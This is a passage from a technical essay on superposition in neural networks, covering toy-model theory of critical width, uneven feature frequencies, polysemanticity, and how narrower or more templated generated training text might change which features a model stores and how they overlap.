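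For a feature that is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it has a fixed magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative, k is 1/p. If features fire on 10 percent of inputs, those in superposition can differ in value by up to a factor of 4.5. At 1 percent, the factor is about 50. When k is 3 or less, no features are in superposition. Superposition therefore favours features of similar value, but sparser inputs allow their values to differ more.

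A feature's value here depends on both how often it appears and how much an error on it adds to the loss. A model can still store a rare feature if errors on it add enough to the loss. The experiments below rule this out by making all features equally important.

### From partial to full representation

Toy networks with only a few features arrange them in regular shapes such as pentagons. Language models have far too many features for this to be a good guide, so Guo and colleagues studied much larger toy networks. Their main experiments used 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at once and strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 2.

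At small widths, some features had directions of nearly equal length, around 1, while the rest had lengths near zero. The features were statistically identical, so the data did not determine which ones the network dropped.

To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio, where s_i is the length of direction i:

r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴

If k directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, r equals k. Adding a direction of length 0.1 to three of length 1 raises r only from 3 to 3.02, so features with very short directions barely affect it. The ratio depends only on relative lengths, and a high r does not guarantee that the network can read every feature accurately.

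As the width grew, r rose smoothly until it reached n. Guo and colleagues call the regime where r is below n partial representation and the regime where r equals n full representation. The critical width m* separates the two. The networks stored more than m features at every width, so even those that dropped features used superposition. The number of stored features per dimension peaked near m* and then fell, because wider networks had no more features to store.

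#### Deriving the critical width

The critical width comes from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of the interference that storing it brings. In this setup, the average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, and each feature fires with probability E/n. Dropping one therefore costs about

(4/3) E/n

which does not depend on the width.

Interference between stored features grows with the number active at once. When a network packs many more than m feature directions into m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. If E features are active on a typical input, they therefore add interference with a variance of about (4/3)E/m to every readout. With 50 active features and a width of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.26, compared with an average signal of 1.

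Most of this interference falls on inactive features, which outnumber active ones by 199 to 1 in this example. A negative bias followed by the ReLU can remove nearly all of it, but the bias also cuts into the signal of active features. Guo and colleagues calculate that the best bias is about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations of the interference, or 3.3 here, where log is the natural logarithm. The fewer features are active, the stronger the filter has to be and the more it damages the signal. The resulting cost per stored feature is approximately

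(2/3) (E²/(nm)) log(n/E)

This equals the cost of dropping the feature at a width of ½ E log(n/E). However, storing one more feature also adds interference to all those already stored, which doubles the effective cost. The network therefore stores the last feature only when the width reaches

m* ≈ E log(n/E)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives 265. Guo and colleagues treat trained networks of width 350 and above as fully representing the features, so the estimate is somewhat low but roughly right. The derivation assumes E is much larger than 1 and much smaller than n.

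How m* scales with E is better established than the constant factor, which depends on the distribution of strengths. In trained networks, m* fell as strengths became more variable, whereas the formula predicts a rise. A fuller numerical version of the calculation reproduces the fall.

Doubling the total number of features from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the predicted m* by 13 percent, from 265 to 300. Doubling the number active at once from 50 to 100 raises it by 74 percent, from 265 to 461. Because of this imbalance, narrower data could raise or lower m*. The imbalance is larger in the theorem of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, which keeps the error small for every possible combination of active features with a linear readout. The toy network minimises only the average error, and its ReLU helps reduce that error.

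#### The loss on each side

Below m*, dropped features account for most of the loss. Far below m*, the loss per feature is close to (4/3)E/n, so making the network a little wider barely reduces it. Well above m*, all of the loss comes from interference and follows the formula for stored features, so doubling the width halves the loss.

Far below m*, doubling the number of active features, E, doubles the loss. Far above m*, the loss grows roughly with the square of E, and going from 50 to 100 active features multiplies it by about 3.5. Denser inputs therefore cause the largest proportional increase in loss in networks wide enough to store every feature.

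### Uneven frequencies

Real features are not equally frequent. Guo and colleagues modelled this by ranking features from most to least common and setting

p_i ∝ i^(−ε)

so that a larger exponent ε makes the frequencies more uneven while E stays fixed. Most of these experiments used 10,000 features with 10 active on average. At ε = 0.2, the most common feature fires about five times as often as the average one, and the rarest fires about 80 percent as often.

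When feature frequencies were uneven, the networks stored common features first and rare ones last as their width increased. More uneven frequencies raised the critical width m*, so a network had to be wider to store every feature, but they also lowered the loss. A higher critical width therefore doesn't mean that a network performs worse.

The rise in m* comes from the rarest features. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to how often it fires, but interference reaches its readout on almost every input. A rarer feature therefore needs a stronger filter to suppress the interference, and the model needs more width for enough of the signal to survive that filter.

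The loss falls partly because a network that has to drop features can now drop the ones that matter least. It also falls in networks that store every feature, because they give common features more space. Guo and colleagues measured this with a leverage score, which is effectively the number of dimensions a feature occupies. The scores add up to m, and the variance of the interference on a feature is inversely proportional to its score. Common features had higher scores and so received less interference, and their biases were less negative. Their directions were also slightly shorter, so length does not reliably indicate frequency among stored features. A calculation based on small departures from equal frequencies predicted the sign of all these changes but overstated their size.

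This account applies only when frequencies are moderately uneven. Guo and colleagues found a clear division between stored and dropped features up to an exponent of about 1. At ε = 2, feature lengths declined continuously with rank, so there was no definite set of stored features to count. Language is close to the edge of this range. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured token frequencies in text and found an exponent close to 1. Steep frequencies and dense inputs are also hard to test together in this setup. With 50 of 10,000 features active, an exponent above 0.70 would require the most common feature to have a firing probability above 1, so the tests of steeper distributions used only one active feature on average.

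### What the toy models leave out

The derivation treats features as independent, but words and topics are not. Guo and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by letting the number of active features vary more from input to input than independence allows, while keeping all features interchangeable, and the critical width rose. They did not make particular features tend to occur together, as "Rosalind" and "Franklin" do.

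The linear representation hypothesis is built into the toy model because W assigns each feature one direction, so the model doesn't account for features like the circle of weekdays. The toy model also has to reconstruct its whole input, whereas a language model benefits from a feature only to the extent that it helps predict later tokens.

The assumption of unlimited data may matter most for rare features. Guo and colleagues drew new inputs at every step, about 300 million in a typical run. With 50 of 10,000 features active in each input, each feature fired about 1.5 million times during training. The theory describes which features are worth storing after that many examples. If a fact appears only five times in a corpus, training may not be able to learn a direction for it at all, whether or not it is worth storing.

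### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues make the broadest comparison between this kind of toy model and real language models. They study two regimes, weak and strong superposition, which roughly correspond to partial and full representation. In weak superposition, a toy network stores little more than m features, and its loss comes from the features it drops. In strong superposition, it stores every feature, and its loss comes from overlaps between them.

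Networks trained with strong weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights at each step, showed weak superposition. Reversing the setting, so that it pushed every direction towards a length of 1, gave strong superposition on the same data. The degree of superposition therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data, so comparisons between corpora need to keep the procedure fixed.

In weak superposition, how fast loss fell with width depended heavily on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.2), the idealised theory gives a loss proportional to m^(−0.2), where m is the width, so doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13 percent. In strong superposition, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width roughly halved it. The loss fell even faster when the frequencies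 were very uneven.

The loss in these networks grew roughly in proportion to E, but in the later formula from Guo and colleagues, it grows almost with the square of E. The results probably differ because that formula applies only when many features are active at once, while Liu and colleagues used 1,000 features and an exponent of 1, which limits E to about 7.5. Nobody has measured E in a language model in a way that shows which case is closer.

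Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities, as its direction. The models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most, and the lengths of the rows indicated that they represented the tokens in superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the exponent of −1 for strong superposition. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

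The agreement is encouraging but not very specific, because random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The result shows that token directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them to limit interference. The wider models were also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss but argue that its contribution probably shrinks at a similar rate. Tokens are also unusually easy features to study because the full list is known. The comparison did not cover features such as a particular scientist or a type of programming error.

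#### A test of the minimum width

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tried to test the critical width on features found by an SAE. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka argue that too narrow a student must drop the teacher's least important features, which sets a floor on its loss however long it trains. Their formula for the critical width is the same E log(n/E), with a constant of 1, and comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

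Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on toy networks with 10 to 40 features, in 48 configurations. Predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93. The abstract also reports a median accuracy above 93 percent, but the text gives 93.9 percent as the mean absolute percentage error, which would make the predictions poor. They also say the formula systematically overestimates the losses, so it is more reliable for ranking them than for estimating their size.

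To test this on a language model, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on three layers of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. At the middle layer, 28,665 latents fired often enough to be counted, and an average of 218 were active per token. Using these values as n and E gives a critical width of 1,065, slightly more than the model's width. They then distilled the model into five students, each also with 24 layers.

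| Student width | Features stored, according to the formula | Predicted loss from dropped features | Measured loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The two loss columns use different units. Sarkar and Deka found that multiplying the prediction by 8.97 and adding a constant baseline of 0.623 reproduced the measured losses almost exactly (R² = 0.993). The fit failed completely without the baseline.

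This is weaker support than the fit suggests. All five students were narrower than the critical width of 1,065, so the experiment never tested what happens above it. A smooth power law with no threshold fitted the same five points slightly better, though with one more free constant. The narrowest student also had 18 million parameters and the widest 405 million, so the effect of width is confounded with that of overall size. The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, so its remaining loss more likely reflects incomplete training. Sarkar and Deka instead take that loss as a sign that the teacher is itself in superposition.

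The critical width of 1,065 also depends on the SAE's training. The penalty on activity largely determines how many latents are active. If it had halved that number while the same latents stayed in use, the critical width would have been about 610. For the earliest of the three layers, the paper's text gives about 7,400 active latents per token, but its results table gives 235.

Finally, Sarkar and Deka trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect six broad properties of a text from a model's activations, such as whether it was in French, contained code or concerned sports. According to the formula, the narrowest student had lost 88 percent of the teacher's features, yet its probes were about as accurate as the teacher's, with an average change of 1.27 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka suggest that each broad property depends on hundreds of features, enough of which survive, and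 that the lost features represent rare, fine distinctions. The probe results fit the theory, but they would also fit a student that had lost far fewer features than the formula predicts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require probes for individual rare features, which Sarkar and Deka leave to future work.

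## What narrower data does to the number and overlap of features

Generated text can be narrower than human text in several ways, and toy-model results suggest that these do not all have effects in the same direction. Rare features may be missing. The remaining features may be more even in frequency, as in a corpus expanded from chosen seed documents, or a few common ones may dominate, as cautious sampling would tend to cause. Less varied text can also be denser, with more features active per token. The table gives the predicted effect of each change alone, assuming independent features, a fixed width and an unchanged training procedure.

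| Change in the data | Features stored | Interference | Critical width (m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail cut | Fewer, unless the network had already dropped the tail | Slightly lower, or unchanged if other features fire more often | Lower |
| Frequencies more even | More, for widths near m* | Higher on common features, lower on rare ones | Lower |
| Frequencies more concentrated | Fewer, for widths near m* | Lower on common features, higher on rare ones | Higher |
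| More features active per token | Fewer, below m* | Higher | Higher |

### Cutting the tail

Removing rare features from the training data changes what a network stores only if the network was storing them. Toy networks store common features first, so a network narrower than m* has already dropped some of the rare ones. A dropped feature has no direction and doesn't interfere with other features, so removing it from the data doesn't change the best arrangement of the rest. The dropped feature only added a constant to the loss, so any arrangement that is better for the reduced data would also have been better for the original data.

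A network wider than m* stores every feature in the data, so it stores one fewer for each feature the data lacks. Its interference may hardly change, though. When the stored features far outnumber the dimensions, the variance of the interference on a readout is about (4/3)E/m. This variance depends on how many features fire together, not on the total number of features, and rare features seldom fire. If the generator fills the gaps with common material, E and the interference return to their old values, even if most of the features are gone.

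The critical width is the width at which a network stores even its rarest features. It falls in either case because the cut removes those features.

### Evening out or concentrating the frequencies

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, networks trained on more even feature frequencies needed less width to store every feature but had a higher loss. Near the critical width, evening out the frequencies lets a network keep features it would otherwise drop. In the five-feature example from Elhage and colleagues, if all five features became equally common, the network would again store the dropped one, as one corner of a pentagon.

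Common features pay for this. They give up some of their space and receive more interference. For networks that store everything, Guo and colleagues calculated that uneven frequencies lower the loss by an amount proportional to

Σ_i (p_i − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average firing probability. Making the frequencies equal gives up this advantage. The calculation holds only for small differences in frequency.

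When feature frequencies are more concentrated, common features get more space, rare ones get less or none, and the loss falls. A model trained on concentrated text could therefore have a lower loss on that text while storing fewer features. This makes training loss a poor measure of how many rare features the model has kept.

Lowering the sampling temperature can concentrate firings in the most common features. If each feature's frequency were proportional to 1/rank and a temperature of 0.7 acted directly on those frequencies, the exponent would rise from 1 to 1.43. The rarest 90 percent of a million features would then fall from 16 percent of all firings to about 0.4 percent. This is only an illustration, because temperature actually acts on the probability of each token in its context.

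Concentrating the frequencies raises m*, but deleting the tail lowers it, even though the tail has nearly vanished by this point. This happens because m* is the width needed to store every feature that occurs, however rarely. The rarer a feature is, the more width the network needs before storing it is worthwhile, but once the feature is gone, the network needs no width for it. A small change in a corpus can therefore shift m* a lot while barely affecting a network that would not have stored the rare features affected. For such a network, the number of features it stores is more informative than m*.

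### Making the text denser

As text becomes denser, the loss from dropping features grows in proportion to E, but the loss from interference grows almost in proportion to E². A network therefore needs more width before it stores every feature.

When a network's width m is below m*, the equal-frequency theory predicts that it stores a fraction m/m* of the features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, m* is 265, so a network of width 230 would store 87 percent of them. With 100 active, m* is 461 and the same network would store 50 percent. This is a rough guide, because the formula predicts a constant number of features per dimension, but trained networks well below m* stored fewer per dimension than those near it. Still, it shows how a corpus could contain every feature of the original corpus and yet produce a model that stores far fewer of them.

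A version of the experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features of unequal importance shows the same effect. When each feature was active on 10 percent of inputs, the network stored all five in two dimensions. At 20 percent, it stored four, as two antipodal pairs. With dense features, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. Superposition decreased as the data became denser because interference between overlapping features came to outweigh the benefit of storing more of them.

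Density can also vary from one passage to the next. Guo and colleagues found that, at the same average density, more variation raised m* and also raised the loss in networks wide enough to store everything. A generator that writes every passage at about the same density would reduce this variation and offset some of the effect of a higher average. The size of the offset in real text is unknown.

### A worked example

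The formula m* = E ln(n/E) puts the tail and density on one scale. Take n = 1,000,000 features, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank and an average of E = 10 active at once. The critical width is

10 × ln(100,000) ≈ 115

Under a 1/rank law, removing the rarest 90 percent of a million features eliminates only 16 percent of firings and lowers E to 8.4. The total firing of the top n features is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58. This sum is 14.39 for the million features and 12.09 for the 100,000 that remain.

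| Corpus | Features (n) | Active on average (E) | Critical width (m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 10 | 115 |
| Rarest 90 percent cut | 100,000 | 8.4 | 79 |
| Rarest 90 percent cut, other features fire more often | 100,000 | 10 | 92 |
| All features kept, density doubled | 1,000,000 | 20 | 216 |

Cutting the number of features from one million to 100,000 lowers m* by 20 to 32 percent, while doubling the density raises it by 88 percent. An increase in E from 10 to about 12.9 would cancel the effect of that cut. Canceling the effect of doubled density would require cutting the million features to about 6,300.

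This does not depend on the particular sizes of the changes. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in n raises m* by

1/ln(n/E) percent

and a 1 percent rise in E raises it by

1 − 1/ln(n/E) percent

Here these are 0.09 for the length of the tail and 0.91 for density, so density has about ten times the effect. With the latent counts that Sarkar and Deka took from Pythia-410M (28,665 in use and 218 active per token), they are 0.20 and 0.80, a ratio of about four. The ratio depends on how sparse the features are, but density has the larger effect in this formula in both cases.

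The figures are less reliable than the comparison between them. The formula assumes equal frequencies, and uneven frequencies raise m*, so the original corpus probably needs more than 115 dimensions. A 1/rank law is also slightly steeper than any distribution Guo and colleagues could test with 10 features active, because no firing probability can exceed 1.

The same limit applies to the example. At E = 10, the most common feature fires on 69 percent of inputs, so its frequency cannot double. The last row of the table therefore uses a slightly different distribution, in which that feature is always on and the others fire 2.04 times as often as before.

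The equal-frequency theory also doesn't give a sensible count of stored features here. For a network of width 60, the rule that it stores a fraction m/m* of the features gives 521,000 on the original corpus but only 76,000 of the remaining 100,000 after the cut. These counts can't both be right for a 1/rank law, because a network with room for the 521,000 most common features should be able to store the 100,000 most common of them, especially with fewer others firing. I would use the formula to compare the effects of tail length and density, not to predict how many features a particular model stores.

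### Why fewer features can still overlap

In the toy model, having fewer features to store doesn't reduce superposition until the number of features gets close to the number of dimensions. If the features are sparse and independent, and there is even one more feature than there are dimensions, the network does better to overlap two features than to drop one, because the two rarely fire together.

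The average amount of overlap hardly changes either. If a network stores r features along directions of equal length in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them cannot be less than about

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

This minimum overlap is the Welch bound, a result from signal processing. Guo and colleagues trained networks whose directions all had to have the same length, and the overlaps settled at the bound. For a model of width 4,096, reducing the stored features from 1,000,000 to 100,000 lowers the bound by less than 4 percent. It falls to half its original value only at about 8,200 features and reaches zero at 4,096.

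Whether superposition has decreased then depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues use the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover to within a given error. If the decoder could recover every feature in this example, that number would fall from 244 to 24, or about a tenth as much superposition. But two randomly chosen features overlap almost as much as before. A study that reports only one of the two measures could easily mislead readers.

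Interference with each feature depends on E and m, not on the number of features. If the number of features falls tenfold and E is unchanged, each remaining feature has ten times as large a share of the dimensions, but the remaining features also fire ten times as often on average, so the two effects cancel. Losing features therefore frees capacity only to the extent that it reduces the total amount of firing.

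#### What a model might do with freed capacity

A toy network has a fixed list of features, so it can only use freed capacity to represent them more accurately. A language model could also use it to represent new features, since any property of the text that helps predict later tokens is a possible feature, and there may be many that the model would store if it had more room. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition acts like a noisy version of a much larger one. If so, a language model that loses some of its features could gain others that only the larger network would have represented.

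The new features might be finer versions of old ones. Generated biographies may mention fewer scientists, but a model trained on them could learn to distinguish a scientist named in an opening sentence from one named in a list of prizes. According to the formula, this kind of splitting requires few extra dimensions. Suppose each of the 100,000 remaining features in the worked example splits into ten versions that never occur together. Only one version fires wherever the original feature did, so E stays at 10 while n returns to a million. The critical width rises from 92 to 115, so 23 more dimensions would accommodate 900,000 more features. This is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that features are independent, and versions that exclude each other are not.

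A model may not fill all the available space in this way. Storing a finer distinction helps only if it improves predictions, and in repetitive text, the finer versions of a feature may all lead to much the same continuation. Training can also leave room unused, as it did in the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained with strong weight decay. The idea that models reuse freed capacity is a conjecture, and I don't know of an experiment that has tested it by changing only the diversity of the training text.

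### When the features fit

Narrower data reduces superposition if the number of useful features falls below the network's width. The network can then give each feature a direction at right angles to the others, so the features don't interfere and overlap can no longer lower the loss.

Very narrow corpora, such as text generated from a handful of templates, might reach this point. For a model of width 4,096 and the million features of the worked example, the generator would have to drop more than 99.5 percent of the features, which would remove 38 percent of all firings under a 1/rank law. Researchers have measured far less narrowing in ordinary generated text. For example, GPT-4o's answers had about 28 percent fewer distinct words per million tokens than human answers, though words are a crude stand-in for features.

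The features could also fit within the model's width if a very wide model is trained on a moderately narrow corpus, or if each layer handles only a small part of the corpus's features. But even when the corpus covers few topics, finer distinctions within them could bring the number of features back above the width.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons might remain even if superposition disappeared. Rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes produces them without any interference. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, incidental polysemanticity, in which two features start training on the same neuron by chance and training then strengthens the overlap, even though other neurons are free.

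An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a small network similar to the usual toy model. The network has n features and at least as many neurons (m ≥ n), and each input contains exactly one feature. It has no biases, and a penalty of strength λ discourages neuron activity. Each feature begins with a small random weight on every neuron.

Two forces then act on the weights w_i of feature i. Reconstructing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Weights larger than

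λ / (1 − ‖w_i‖²)

grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the feature's total length ‖w_i‖ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. The winner is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

Any two features have a probability of 1/m of starting with the same neuron in the lead. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training pushes one or both off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false reading is negative, so the ReLU at the output sets it to zero. The two features then share the neuron at no cost, and nothing in training separates them. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

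n² / (4m)

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256 for the smallest network and 4 out of 4,096 for the largest. Avoiding polysemantic neurons would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

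The same formula predicts that once a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, narrowing the data to leave fewer features would make incidental polysemanticity rarer. With 4,096 neurons, it gives 1,024 polysemantic ones for 4,096 features, 256 for 2,048 features and about 10 for 410. A researcher who found many polysemantic neurons in the first case could easily mistake them for evidence of superposition.

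The toy set-up makes this kind of sharing unusually easy. Because no two features occur together, putting two on opposite sides of a neuron never causes an error. If they did occur together, their contributions would partly cancel, and training would tend to separate them. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features fired independently and often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, so the assumption is fairly realistic. Both could be right, since the outcome should depend on how often features co-occur and how long training lasts, and the experiment varied neither.

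The penalty on activity is another limitation, because it drives each feature onto a single neuron and few modern networks use one. The report suggests, but does not test, that other causes, such as the nonlinearity in a layer, could have a similar effect. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that too weak a penalty left neurons more polysemantic and too strong a penalty hurt task performance. This is compatible with the report's result, because a penalty can stop each feature from spreading over many neurons and still leave some pairs of features on the same neuron. The same paper found that starting with negative biases, without any penalty, made neurons respond to single features about as well as the best penalty did, and with a lower loss. The training procedure alone can therefore considerably change the number of polysemantic neurons.

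It is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in language models is incidental. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training. If the neuron came to represent two features by chance, each copy might take over one of them. They offer this as a possible remedy and did not test it, but it could also help distinguish neurons that represent several features by chance from those that do so for lack of space.

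## Repeated phrasing and features that occur together

The predictions so far are based on the assumption that features occur independently, but features in real text are correlated. A generator that uses the same formats and sentence patterns for many subjects could make them more strongly correlated than they are in human writing. Toy networks arrange correlated features differently from independent ones.

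### Templates in generated text

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word of a text with its part of speech and listed the most frequent sequences, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "a quiet film about a lonely farmer" and "the sharp rise in the annual deficit" follow the same template but have no words in common.

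When nine models summarised film reviews, about 95 percent of their summaries contained a six-word template, compared with 38 percent of the human-written ones. But longer texts have more room for templates, and the per-word gap between model and human summaries varied widely by model. GPT-4o used 0.041 templates per word, almost the same as the 0.040 in human summaries, while Llama-3-70B used 0.151. For news, all nine models used roughly two to three times as many templates per word as human writers. For medical reviews, which are formulaic, human writers used more templates per word than seven of the nine models did.

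Sampling settings had little effect on how often templates appeared. For one of the models, OLMo-7B, between 96 and 98 percent of the film summaries contained a template at every temperature and top-p setting that Shaib and colleagues tried. About three-quarters of this model's templates were also among the most common patterns in a sample of its training text, compared with about a third of other sequences. The model seems mostly to repeat patterns that are common in its training data.

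Counts of single phrases can show a larger gap. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares human texts with similar texts by language models. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the generated English corpus and 7 times in the human one. The phrase comes mainly from models trained to follow instructions and is rare or absent in the output of other models.

Generators also overproduce certain kinds of content. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), 81 percent of model-written maths problems were computation tasks, compared with about 49 percent of human-written ones. Model-written comments on essays were 27 to 50 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human comments on the same topic. Masking superficial variation widened this gap to 48 to 59 percent, so some of the models' apparent variety was only in the surface wording.

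### From templates to correlated features

None of these measurements shows that features became more correlated, and repetition alone is not enough to infer it. Two features are positively correlated if the presence of one makes the other more likely than usual. If every text in a corpus had numbered headings, the headings could not correlate with anything, because they would never be absent. A format correlates with certain content when it appears more often with that content than with the rest. Mixing human and generated text could easily cause this, because the generator's formats would occur mainly with the topics in its prompts.

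Some evidence suggests that models learn such links. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using one sentence pattern for each of these domains. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92 percent of facts correctly when the pattern matched the domain, but 51 percent when the pattern came from another domain. The model had evidently tied sentence structure to subject matter. This result concerns behaviour, so it does not show whether their representations share directions.

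### Interference that helps

To study feature directions, Prieto and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' toy network on data with real correlations. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as "the". Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each word that occurred there and a 0 for the rest. They used about 1.6 million training inputs.

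Interference between words that tend to occur together is informative, whereas interference between independent words is only noise for the network to filter out. For example, "Christmas" is more likely in a passage that contains "December", so it helps if the representations of the two words overlap positively, because "December" then raises the network's estimate of "Christmas".

How far this can go depends on the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of features varies together. Its rank is the number of separate patterns needed to account for all the variation. Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m strongest patterns, as in the standard technique of principal component analysis. If the rank is no greater than m, this network reconstructs every feature perfectly. A feature's own direction supplies ‖w_i‖² f_i of its reading. With features measured relative to their averages,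 the interference must then equal

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i

which is exactly the part of the signal that is still missing. Imagine 12 features spaced evenly around a circle, whose values all follow from two underlying numbers. In two dimensions, each feature's direction has a squared length of 1/6, so its own contribution supplies a sixth of the reading and the other eleven features supply the rest.

The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and negative bias still help remove it.

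A small width and weight decay both favour shared patterns. Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights. Filtering requires directions with a length of about 1, so its sum is roughly the number of stored features, while the sum for shared patterns is the width, m. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, storing every word by filtering would give a sum of about 10,000, compared with 200 for shared patterns.

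### Clusters and a circle of months

At a width of 200, the trained network's word directions clustered by meaning, with groups such as sports and proper names. The science words had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They judged the clustering from two-dimensional plots, and three plotting methods gave similar results.

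Clusters also formed among words that the network reconstructed badly. A rare word can therefore lie close to related words even though the network has kept little of what distinguishes it from them. A researcher who looked only at the clusters could overestimate how much a model trained on narrow text had stored.

The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order, which matches how often the months occur together in the articles. January, for example, appears with February and December more often than with August. In the network of width 1,000, no two of these vectors were at right angles, but a purely linear decoder still reproduced 98 percent of their variation.

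"Christmas" shows how the two kinds of interference combine. When it was the only word in the input, the network gave it a reading of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the test inputs that contained it, the other words improved the reading. When the supporting words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the false signal. At a width of 800, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variation for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, so helpful interference adds to filtering but does not replace it.

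The same correlations can also produce different feature geometries at different widths. Prieto and colleagues made toy data with 12 features whose correlations run around a circle, like those of the months. The ReLU network arranged the features in a circle at widths below 6 and in antipodal pairs at widths from 6 to 10. Twelve features make six pairs, so six dimensions are just enough to keep the pairs from interfering with one another. At a width of 12, each feature had its own dimension. A difference in geometry between two models therefore does not by itself show that their training texts had different correlations.

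A change in correlations can also leave the geometry intact. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near one another. They deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from statistics for English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months carry the same pattern. In a simplified model, they proved that changing a fixed number of word pairs has less effect as more words share the pattern.

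By extension, a stock phrase that links a few words should have little effect on the main patterns, but a tone or format that changes the frequencies of thousands of words could add another strong pattern.

### Stronger regularities and shared subspaces

If templates make features easier to predict from one another, fewer patterns will account for most of the variation. A network with limited width, or one trained with weight decay, should then place these related features in a shared subspace instead of giving them well-separated directions. This prediction comes from toy networks, and the experiments above did not compare human and generated text.

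Guo, Liu and Gore found that a network needs more width when the number of active features varies more from input to input. In their data, the features that fired together were chosen at random, so the network had no pattern to use. With templates, the same features would fire together each time, so their result may not apply.

Correlation could also reduce how much extra width denser text requires. When Prieto and colleagues made each input cover more text, more words were active in each input, but fewer patterns accounted for 95 percent of the variation, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. The formula for the critical width assumes independent features, so it accounts for the additional active words but not for the smaller number of patterns. It may therefore overstate how much width dense, repetitive text requires.

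### Two features that always appear together

In the extreme case, two features merge completely. Suppose a generator includes a numbered list whenever its tone is formal, and never otherwise. Call the directions for "formal tone" and "numbered list" w_a and w_b, and let both features have strength 1 when present. The activation is then always either zero or w_a + w_b. With no bias, the toy network reconstructs both features perfectly if

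⟨w_a, w_a + w_b⟩ = ⟨w_b, w_a + w_b⟩ = 1

Two perpendicular directions of length 1 reconstruct both features with zero error, and so does a single shared direction in which each feature has length 1/√2. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't favour storing the features separately. The shared direction uses one dimension instead of two and half the total squared weight, so a limit on width or weight decay would favour it. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated pairs merged in this way when a network had too few dimensions to store both.

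The merged direction fails when one feature occurs without the other. A formal letter without a list would give a reading of ½ for each feature, and so would a chatty recipe with numbered steps. The two texts produce the same activation, so neither a later layer nor an SAE could distinguish them. This failure is different from an SAE merging features that the model stores separately.

Now let the features separate in 5 percent of inputs. They appear together in 50 percent, each appears alone in 2.5 percent, and neither appears in the remaining 45 percent. Their correlation is 0.90. If the network keeps them merged, both readings are wrong by ½ whenever the features separate, so the average squared error is

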